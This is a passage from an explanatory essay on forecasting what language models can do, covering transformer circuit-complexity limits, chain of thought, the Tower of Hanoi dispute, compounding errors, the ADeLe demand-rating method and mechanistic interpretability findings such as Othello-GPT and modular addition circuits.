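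The experiments on ciphers, number bases and sliding tiles all fit his view, but they involve old or very small models. More recently, Claude Opus 5 improved much less on the Witness puzzles than on ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence for it. But o1 was almost perfect at second-letter acronyms, which are rare in text and which OpenAI had no obvious reason to train it on, so some of what it learned from other problems apparently carried over. Sutskever's claim is about how well models generalise overall, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which untrained tasks will benefit in this way.

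## Predicting failures from limits on computation

Some predictions about a network follow from its design and hold for any training text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. In each layer, it updates every token's list by mixing in numbers from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and passing the result through a small network. After the last layer, it produces the next token.

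A transformer is like an office with one clerk per token. In each round, every clerk reads the cards of the clerks to the left and writes a new card. After a fixed number of rounds, the last clerk announces the answer. A longer input adds clerks but not rounds, so the office is good at work the clerks can divide among themselves but bad at work where each step depends on the one before.

### Two cups and five cups

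Suppose someone puts a ball under one of two cups and reads out a long list of moves, each either "swap" or "stay". To find the ball, you only need to count the swaps. If the number is even, the ball is where it started. The clerks can split this counting between them.

With five cups, each swap involves a particular pair, and the order of the swaps matters, so counting isn't enough. The obvious method is to follow the ball from one swap to the next. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows a way to share out the work.)

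Computer scientists describe this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with a depth that stays the same as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The two-cup task is in TC⁰.

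*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers without writing any intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because a small circuit of fixed depth can do the work of each layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is fixed too. The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything had assumed infinite precision.

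The theorem doesn't put any particular task out of reach, because nobody has proved that the five-cup task lies outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are the same. Other tasks depend on similar conjectures:

| Task | A transformer that answers immediately cannot do it at every length, unless |
|---|---|
| Following a ball under five cups | TC⁰ = NC¹ |
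| Finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | TC⁰ = NL |
| Finding out whether a set of linear equations has a solution with no negative numbers | TC⁰ = P |
| Finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC⁰ = NP |

Each class contains the one above it, so the claims lower in the table rest on safer assumptions. Most computer scientists think all four equations are false, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists TC⁰ = P as an open question.

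One limit does not depend on a conjecture. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that such circuits cannot determine, for lists of every length, whether most of the votes are "yes".

All these results concern perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, without specifying how long the inputs must be. A forecaster could use them to predict that a model answering immediately will eventually fail to track five cups, but not whether it will fail after ten swaps or ten thousand.

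### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought changes the situation because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the clerks then get a full new set of rounds. With five cups, the model can write the ball's position after every swap, so each pass only has to deal with one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens. The table includes a later, tighter result for very short chains, which Kolaitis and Sengupta report:

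| Length of the chain of thought | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n (about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Five cups, and any other task that means updating one of a fixed number of states |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

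Proofs show that a somewhat idealised transformer has the abilities in the last two rows, but it is still a conjecture that a model without a chain of thought lacks them.

Today's leading models usually reason in writing before they answer, so the TC⁰ limit matters mainly when they answer immediately. For written reasoning, the theory gives a rough idea of how much a model has to write. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that some problems in P would require a chain of thought too long to be practical with a large model.

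The limit also applies to only one kind of system. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that run the same layers repeatedly, which adds steps without adding text. But Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design whose computation can be split across processors as easily as a transformer's will have similar limits. Developers can train transformers on so much text because of this ease of splitting, so they may not be able to escape the limit without losing that advantage.

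### What a network can express and what it learns

Some transformer can solve the two-cup task without writing anything, but training may not find it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen. One task was parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s and is the two-cup task in another form. The networks did no better than chance on strings at least five tokens longer than those in training.

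To explain which tasks carry over to longer inputs, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a programming language in which each line does something that one transformer layer can do. A program can compare all the tokens at once or find an earlier copy of a token, but it cannot contain loops or do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to learn a method that works on longer inputs if:

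- one transformer can do the task at every length
- someone can write the method as a short RASP-L program
- the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs

According to the conjecture, tasks that look alike to us can differ in difficulty for a transformer. Copying "a c d b" is easy, because the transformer can find the letter it has just written in the original and write the one after it. This doesn't work for "a b a a b", where "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by another "a", so the transformer has to keep track of its exact position. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 different letters copied strings of 50 perfectly, but when letters repeated, they could not copy strings longer than those in training.

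Addition shows how much the format matters. In 381 + 619 = 1000, a model that writes the answer from left to right starts with the 1, which is there only because the units add up to ten and the carry passes through every column. If the first number were 380, the answer would be 999, so the model has to work through the whole sum before writing anything.

If it writes the digits in reverse, it needs only one new column at a time:

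| Column | Sum | Digit to write | How the model can tell what to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 | 1 + 9 is at least ten, so carry 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 8 + 1 would give 9, but the digit written is 0, so a carry came in and another goes out |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | 0 | The same |
| Thousands | 1 | 1 | Nothing more to carry |

The researchers also had to label each digit with its position, whether the digits were in normal or reversed order. On 50-digit sums in which the carry passed through every digit, most networks trained on reversed sums of more than 40 digits made no errors, while networks trained on sums in normal order failed.

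Random sums rarely have long carries, so a network can do well in training with a method that looks only a few columns ahead, much like the faulty adding program discussed earlier. When Zhou and colleagues included many more long carries in the training sums, networks learned the normal order too, as the third condition predicts. Networks could also learn parity when they wrote down, at each step, whether the count so far was odd or even.

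Researchers already knew that parity and addition are hard for transformers, so the successful changes of format are better evidence for the conjecture than the original failures. The conjecture is hard to apply to a new task because a short program may exist even if nobody can find one, and finding the shortest program that fits a set of examples is probably impractical. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will succeed. Their networks also learned one task each, whereas a chatbot has learned from text about many.

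### When no small part of the input gives a clue

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, identify another obstacle to learning. Suppose fourteen people hold hands, either in one ring or in two rings of seven. You get a jumbled list of who is holding whose hand and have to say whether Ann and Bob are in the same ring. You can easily find out by starting at Ann and going round her ring, but any six handholds on the list look the same whether there is one ring or two. A learner that considers only a few handholds at a time will never do better than guessing, so it has no partial success to improve on.

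They call the number of tokens a solver must consider together to get any useful clue, even if it knows how often each token occurs, the task's "globality degree". For this task, the degree is at least the number of people in the smaller rings. They conjecture that transformers can learn a task efficiently only if its degree stays constant as the input gets longer, and they have proved this for a version with three rings. In experiments, a network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task with rings of seven or more, even after 100,000 rounds of training.

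Letting the network write intermediate text helps only if training shows it what to write, as when the training examples go round the ring one person at a time. The theorem assumes that the network starts from random settings, so it does not directly apply to chatbots, which have already been trained on many worked solutions. But it suggests that those solutions matter so much because, on a task like this, a network without them would have no partial success to improve on.

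### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported failures in models that reason at length. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested the models on four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping two sets of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

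The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning at length helped on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limits. They did no better when the prompt contained the full solution method. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

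In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the failures on the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, the 8,191 moves needed for 13 discs take about 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. In another user's replication, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The river crossings with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, yet models were still marked wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. But he ran only a few trials, and the standard program for this puzzle is widely available.

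The objection that some river crossings were impossible was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version of the paper, along with every Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs. But most of their finding still held. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they could have reached their output limit. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and models failed river crossings with only three pairs, which need 11 moves.

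### How small errors add up

There is another possible explanation, which is that the models knew what to do but made occasional slips. If each move is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the solution, the chance of getting through T moves is:

> P = p^T

Ten discs need 1,023 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
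|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. The success rate therefore falls steeply as discs are added, even if the model is equally reliable on every move. This would also explain why supplying the method made no difference. If the model already knows the method and makes its mistakes in carrying it out, being told the method doesn't help.

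Shojaee and colleagues reply that random choice did not cause the failures, because one model, DeepSeek-R1, still failed when they made it always choose the most probable token. This result is inconclusive, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Their own figures are a stronger objection to a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, then at a constant error rate it should have solved eight discs about two times in three. Instead it usually failed, and did so early. It must therefore have made more mistakes per move when there were more discs, perhaps because it had more to keep track of.

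*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the two effects by keeping ten discs throughout and varying only how many moves the model has to write. The prompt gives a rule for which disc to move: it is the position, counting from the right, of the last 1 in the move's number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, so the third disc moves. The discs' labels are also shuffled, so a memorised solution would not work. The pattern of failures fitted a formula for how small errors accumulate, which the paper presents as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

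This doesn't explain the river crossings, where Claude often went wrong by the fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the failure has more to do with how rarely those versions appear in text than with their length.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported solving the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error and without using a better model. The system prompts a model for one move at a time and gives it only the information needed for that move, which keeps earlier text from causing errors. It discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, and samples repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes.

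If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right one wins the vote with probability:

> 1 ÷ [ 1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k ]

Suppose p is 99%. Without voting, the system has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without a mistake. With a lead of three votes, it makes about one mistake in a million moves, so its chance of a flawless run is about 34%. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the model gets a particular move wrong most of the time, voting makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

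People had divided the task into steps beforehand, and Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question how a system could find the best division itself. For the Tower of Hanoi, finding this division was most of the problem. The result is therefore strong evidence that a system built from unreliable parts can complete a long task, but little evidence about whether the model could have planned the solution.

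Tools can also stop errors from building up. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models failed on long chains of logical steps when they worked only in text, but their accuracy per step stayed much steadier when they could write and run code. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that networks of a different design, which keep a running summary of their input, could handle logical graphs of 1,000 nodes once they had a search tool.

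Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model with a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software can do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason to forbid software in an exam, but people predicting what a model will do at work should test it with the tools it will have there.

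### Steps and understanding

The circuit results apply to every transformer of the relevant kind, including those nobody has built yet. A claim that a task requires understanding must be equally general, and benchmark scores cannot establish that generality. But the proofs show only that a task requires a certain number of sequential steps. A simple device with five states can follow the five cups perfectly without understanding anything. These results show that a solver must have enough steps to carry out a method, much as the Summation Room shows at most that it must have a method.

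Failure is no better a guide to whether a task requires understanding. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves in one go, though Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. A program of a few lines gets every move right.

We may learn more about a model's understanding from what it does when a task is too long to do by hand. Someone who understands the puzzle can see that the moves follow a pattern, and might write a program or explain the pattern and stop. The model that broke off because its answer was getting too long seems to have done something like this. But in other failed attempts, models settled on a wrong answer early and spent the rest of their reasoning on it, which suggests they had not noticed the problem.

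## Predicting success by rating what each task demands

A model's average benchmark score depends on how hard the questions were, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on any particular question. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem with the example of a high jumper. If you know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, you can't tell whether she will clear the next bar, because you don't know how high the earlier ones were. It is much more useful to know that she can jump two metres.

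*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the most developed attempt to measure how demanding a task is, a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Some of the same researchers also ran the 2024 study of whether easy questions are safe. They rate how much each question demands of various abilities, without looking at any model's answers, and compare the ratings with what a given model can do. Predictions from training or computation apply to particular kinds of task, but ADeLe is meant to work for almost any question in text.

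### Rating a question

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without demanding more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions per level.

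Suppose every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? The correct answer is that nothing follows. The researchers suggest that this question may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

They want a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they use a rule of thumb about people:

> share of people who can answer a question at level l ≈ 1 ÷ 10^(l − 1)

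Nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the levels run roughly from primary school to graduate study.

Nobody has yet calibrated the levels on real people, and at least one of the researchers' examples does not fit the rule. In that example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. At that level, only one person in 1,000 should get it right, but most five-year-olds do.

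GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 50 questions per scale. Three of them rated each question separately and discussed it if their ratings differed by two levels or more. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the agreed human ratings, and researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good. But the index penalizes small differences only lightly. By the usual formula, two raters one level apart on every question would still score 0.83.

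The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. A good test of an ability should include questions that vary widely in how much of that ability they demand, and those questions should demand little else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mainly tested whether a model could pick out details from the text it was given.

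### From answers to an ability profile

To profile a model, researchers have it answer the questions and work out, for each ability, what share it gets right at each level. Most questions need several abilities, so they count a question towards an ability only if it demands no more of any other. A question at level 3 for logic and level 5 for natural science would not count towards the logic curve. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

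> P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability, meaning the level at which it gets half the questions right.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in a preprint with the same title that adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

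The researchers profiled 15 models, from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10% of all the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. Larger models' main advantage was more knowledge. Models that reason at length were better at mathematics, logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability.

The researchers can compare a system's ability profile with a question's demands. Suppose a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They would predict failure, because the question needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The comparison also explains the failure and suggests that improving the second ability would fix it.

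This reasoning assumes that a single shortfall is enough to ruin an answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that turns the gap between each ability and demand into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), and averages the results. It gives a different answer for the same example:

| Ability | Demand | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
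| 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The geometric mean of these probabilities is 52%, so the formula gives the system about an even chance on a question it should fail. The full formula also includes how easy the question is to guess. With 18 abilities, a shortfall in one would lower the result even less. The formula predicted real results fairly well, but the researchers' main predictor does better because it learns from data how the demands combine.

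### How well the ratings predict success

The main predictor is a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. For each question, it takes the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each model needs its own predictor, trained on its past right and wrong answers.

The researchers judged predictors by their discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives 100 questions an 80% chance each and the model gets 70 of them right, the gap is 0.10.

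They compared their predictor with two others that work directly from the text of the question. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned, or given extra training, to predict success. The table gives discrimination, with calibration error in brackets:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
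|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model was just as good at telling successes from failures, though it took 300 hours to train instead of four seconds. The ratings did better on new tasks and new benchmarks. The embeddings worked fairly well on new tasks but were no better than guessing on new benchmarks.

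The results for new benchmarks are the closest to ordinary use, where people ask questions unlike those in any test. A discrimination of 0.747 means the predictor puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. That figure is an average across models that differed widely. On new benchmarks, discrimination was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1, down from 0.853 on familiar tasks. Today's leading models reason at length as o1 does, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the set of questions, especially a shortage of very hard ones.

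A much simpler method came surprisingly close to the full set of ratings. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues report asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and training a predictor on that rating alone. Its discrimination on new benchmarks was 0.699, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama's. It achieved about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, it did slightly better than the full set (0.703 and 0.710, compared with 0.691 and 0.703).

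The single rating was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.090, and it cannot explain why a model fails. But these results suggest that much of the method's success comes from a language model's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones. The detailed scales add a modest but useful improvement, and a predictor using only six of the 19 numbers still reached 0.742 on new benchmarks.

### Unusual, long and guessable questions

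Three of the 19 numbers describe the question more than the abilities it calls for. One of these, atypicality, is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or web pages. A model may have memorized the answer to a common question, so a right answer to an unusual one is better evidence of ability. This fits what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers. However, GPT-4o only estimates how common a question is, without checking any training data.

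Volume is how long a competent person would need to complete the task, on a logarithmic scale. An exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than one with a single addition, but it needs no more mathematical ability. Unguessability is the chance that a guess is wrong, so a four-option multiple-choice question scores 75 out of 100.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much these three numbers contribute:

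| Numbers the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Everything except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

A predictor that uses only the three numbers achieves more than half of the full predictor's improvement over guessing. Removing them from the full predictor barely affects its performance, because they overlap with the other ratings. Questions that demand a lot of reasoning also tend to be long and unusual.

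The researchers conclude that common benchmarks partly measure whether questions are familiar, long or easy to guess. Designers could avoid this by varying these features separately from the ability they want to test.

### Whether models can reason

Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the ADeLe study resolves the debate by showing that the two sides used tests at very different levels.

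In the study, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, whose typical questions are at levels 2 and 1 on those scales. It got 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, where typical demands are around 4 or even 5. People could disagree about whether the model can reason, depending on which test they looked at.

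Levels also explain why the same model did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% and 61.8%). GPQA needs less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge.

This explains disagreements that come from comparing different scores, but it does not settle what a right answer proves. Someone who thinks that a model gets GSM8K questions right by matching them to familiar patterns will not change their mind because the questions are rated level 2. Levels also don't easily explain why a model decodes text whose letters are shifted by 13 places but not by 12, since both need exactly the same reasoning. The atypicality scale might detect that difference, but then the explanation would be familiarity, not the level of reasoning.

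### Human scales and model raters

The general abilities come from research on people, animals and AI, but the levels depend on how many people could answer. This is a problem for a method meant to predict how systems with uneven abilities will perform. The car wash question is easy for people, so it would presumably get low ratings on every scale, yet many models got it wrong. The same goes for a sliding puzzle that is one move from the solution.

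Zhou and colleagues do not assume that models' abilities are organised like people's. If a model is bad at simple spatial questions, its spatial curve will show this. But a weakness shows up clearly only if it matches one of the scales. A model could still have a good profile if it does well on most everyday questions but fails to account for things that have to be at the destination. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge in the supplement that two very similar wordings of a question would typically get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly.

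Another worry is that a language model used as the rater may misjudge a question for the same reason that a model answers it wrongly. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies rubrics that human experts wrote. Some evidence supports them. In the sample that people also rated, GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters had almost no overall correlation with its own wrong answers, though the correlation varied a lot between scales. Ratings from another company's model, DeepSeek-V3, had nearly the same predictive power, but models from different companies could share blind spots.

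Building the profiles and predictors also requires a model's answers to thousands of questions. The researchers made a shorter set of 6,179 questions that gives similar profiles, but someone still has to run the model on it. ADeLe can therefore predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but not which abilities the next model will have.

### Ability and understanding

None of the scales is called "understanding", although the descriptions of the verbal comprehension and knowledge scales use the word. A high demand for verbal comprehension means roughly that few people could answer the question, but a feasible system might still answer it without understanding the text. A model that found a shortcut to all the level 4 questions would get the same ability score as one that understood them.

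In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object to the more general assumption that good performance reflects a hidden property called intelligence. They argue that evaluators should simply measure how widely and reliably a model performs. Their objection also applies to some extent to ability profiles. The main ADeLe predictor uses the ratings and the model's past answers but not the model's profile, so accurate predictions don't show that the model has 18 separate abilities.

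But an average over many tasks cannot predict which questions a model will get wrong. Dhar and colleagues recognise this and want to plot success against difficulty, so they need a scale of difficulty as well. They then measure generality as 1 ÷ S, where S is the spread of a model's successes:

> S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success.

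If a model gets everything right up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it, S² is H³/12. A model that stops at difficulty 2 then has a generality of 1.22, while one that stops at difficulty 4 has a generality of only 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The measure therefore at least needs an adjustment for how capable a model is.

### Matching systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues use profiles to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people know which of its answers to check. If they don't know, they have to check everything, which takes up most of the time the AI saved.

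Their 18 abilities differ from ADeLe's and include kinds of memory, planning and communication. They profiled six AI systems with benchmark questions rated in much the same way as ADeLe's, and tested the procedure on simulated systems whose abilities they knew. For the jobs, they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their work. They reason that workers are good judges of what their own jobs involve but not of what an AI can do, and that jobs change more slowly than models.

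Importance ratings are less exact than ratings of questions. An accountant may say that attention to detail is very important, but that doesn't specify how much of it the work requires. The resulting score shows how well a system's strengths match what matters most in the job, but not whether the system is good enough to do it. Prunty and colleagues used importance because rating the demands of real work would need either a lot of employees' time or collections of example tasks that mostly don't exist. They recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

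They also found that different kinds of work call for largely the same core abilities. If so, the scores may be more useful for telling AI systems apart than for identifying suitable jobs.

### Asking the model itself

Some researchers have tried to predict a model's success from its own uncertainty. They check whether its repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, or train it to produce a special signal when it lacks the answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods usually require running the model first and often require access to its internal workings. They say these methods perform no better than outside predictors. In the SciPredict experiments too, experts' ratings predicted models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

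If GPT-4o had special knowledge of its own abilities, its simple difficulty ratings should predict its own results better than a similar model's results. On familiar tasks, they predicted both about equally well, with discrimination of 0.768 for GPT-4o and 0.766 for Llama-3.1-405B, which had similar overall accuracy. GPT-4o seems to have been judging how hard the questions were in general. But the researchers had asked it only to do that, and its ratings might have predicted its own results better if they had asked about its own chances of success.

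### Models near the top of the scale

The strongest model in the ADeLe study, o1, is now several generations old. It already got 84% of the questions right, and few of them are at level 5 or above. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, presents the same 16,108 questions. A model from late 2026 would probably get nearly all of them right, leaving few failures to learn from.

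Its ability scores would also depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. They add this imaginary point to extend the curves past level 5, and give it half the total weight in the fit. The assumption matters little for a model that fails most level 5 questions, but it would largely determine the score of a model that gets nearly all of them right, because the data could not show where that model's success starts to fall.

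The levels also lose their meaning for very hard questions. By the rule of thumb, one person in ten billion could answer a level 11 question, but the world has fewer than ten billion people. AI agents have already settled mathematical questions that nobody had answered before, and we can't assign those a level by counting the people who can answer them.

Zhou and colleagues propose a further rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the present one rates at the top of its scale. With enough hard questions, the method might work as well for new models as it did for GPT-4o. The weaker results for o1 are a reason to doubt this, but the shortage of hard questions could also explain them.

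Adding harder questions would not be enough to make the predictor cover the faults that users now complain about. The researchers used only text questions with an objectively right answer that a program could check, and left out tasks with several valid answers. Mollick's literature course and 182-page paper have no single right answer, so the current predictor could not have predicted that the course would be joyless or the paper far too long.

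## Looking for understanding inside the model

Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to tell understanding from shortcuts by studying how a network produces its answers. They have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can record every number inside a network, change any of them, and run the network again to see the effect.

### Concepts, facts and principles

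In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and look for evidence of each inside networks.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. A "feature" is a pattern in the numbers inside a model's layers that stands for something. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. To check that the feature influenced the model's answers, they set it to ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

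State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things that are connected in the world, such as Marie Curie and physics, and can include keeping track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of tracking is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show what is on the board. Researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the network's moves were legal on the altered board.

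Simpler probes had failed when researchers used them to look for "black" and "white". Another team succeeded with simple probes by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead, so a probe's failure may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong thing.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule. The evidence for it is a circuit, a group of connected parts of the model that together carry out a general procedure. The clearest example comes from arithmetic.

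Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models always work in these ways. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by that point. They also distinguish between using a rule learned in training and discovering a new one on the spot, which the ARC puzzles require.

### Three ways to add

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a network much like the one Freeborn trained to add modulo 113. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by turning. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps and then 71 more, which takes it once around the circle and on to 13. This gives the right answer, 126 − 113 = 13, without dividing.

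The network then has to work out which number it has landed on. It gives every possible answer c a score, roughly:

> score(c) = sum over several speeds k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Each speed k is a separate circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. On a slow circle its neighbours score almost as much, while a fast circle separates the neighbours but also gives high scores to some distant numbers. Combining circles solves both problems. Nanda's network used five speeds, but three are enough to show how this works for 55 + 71:

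| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.849 | 2.84 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.96 |

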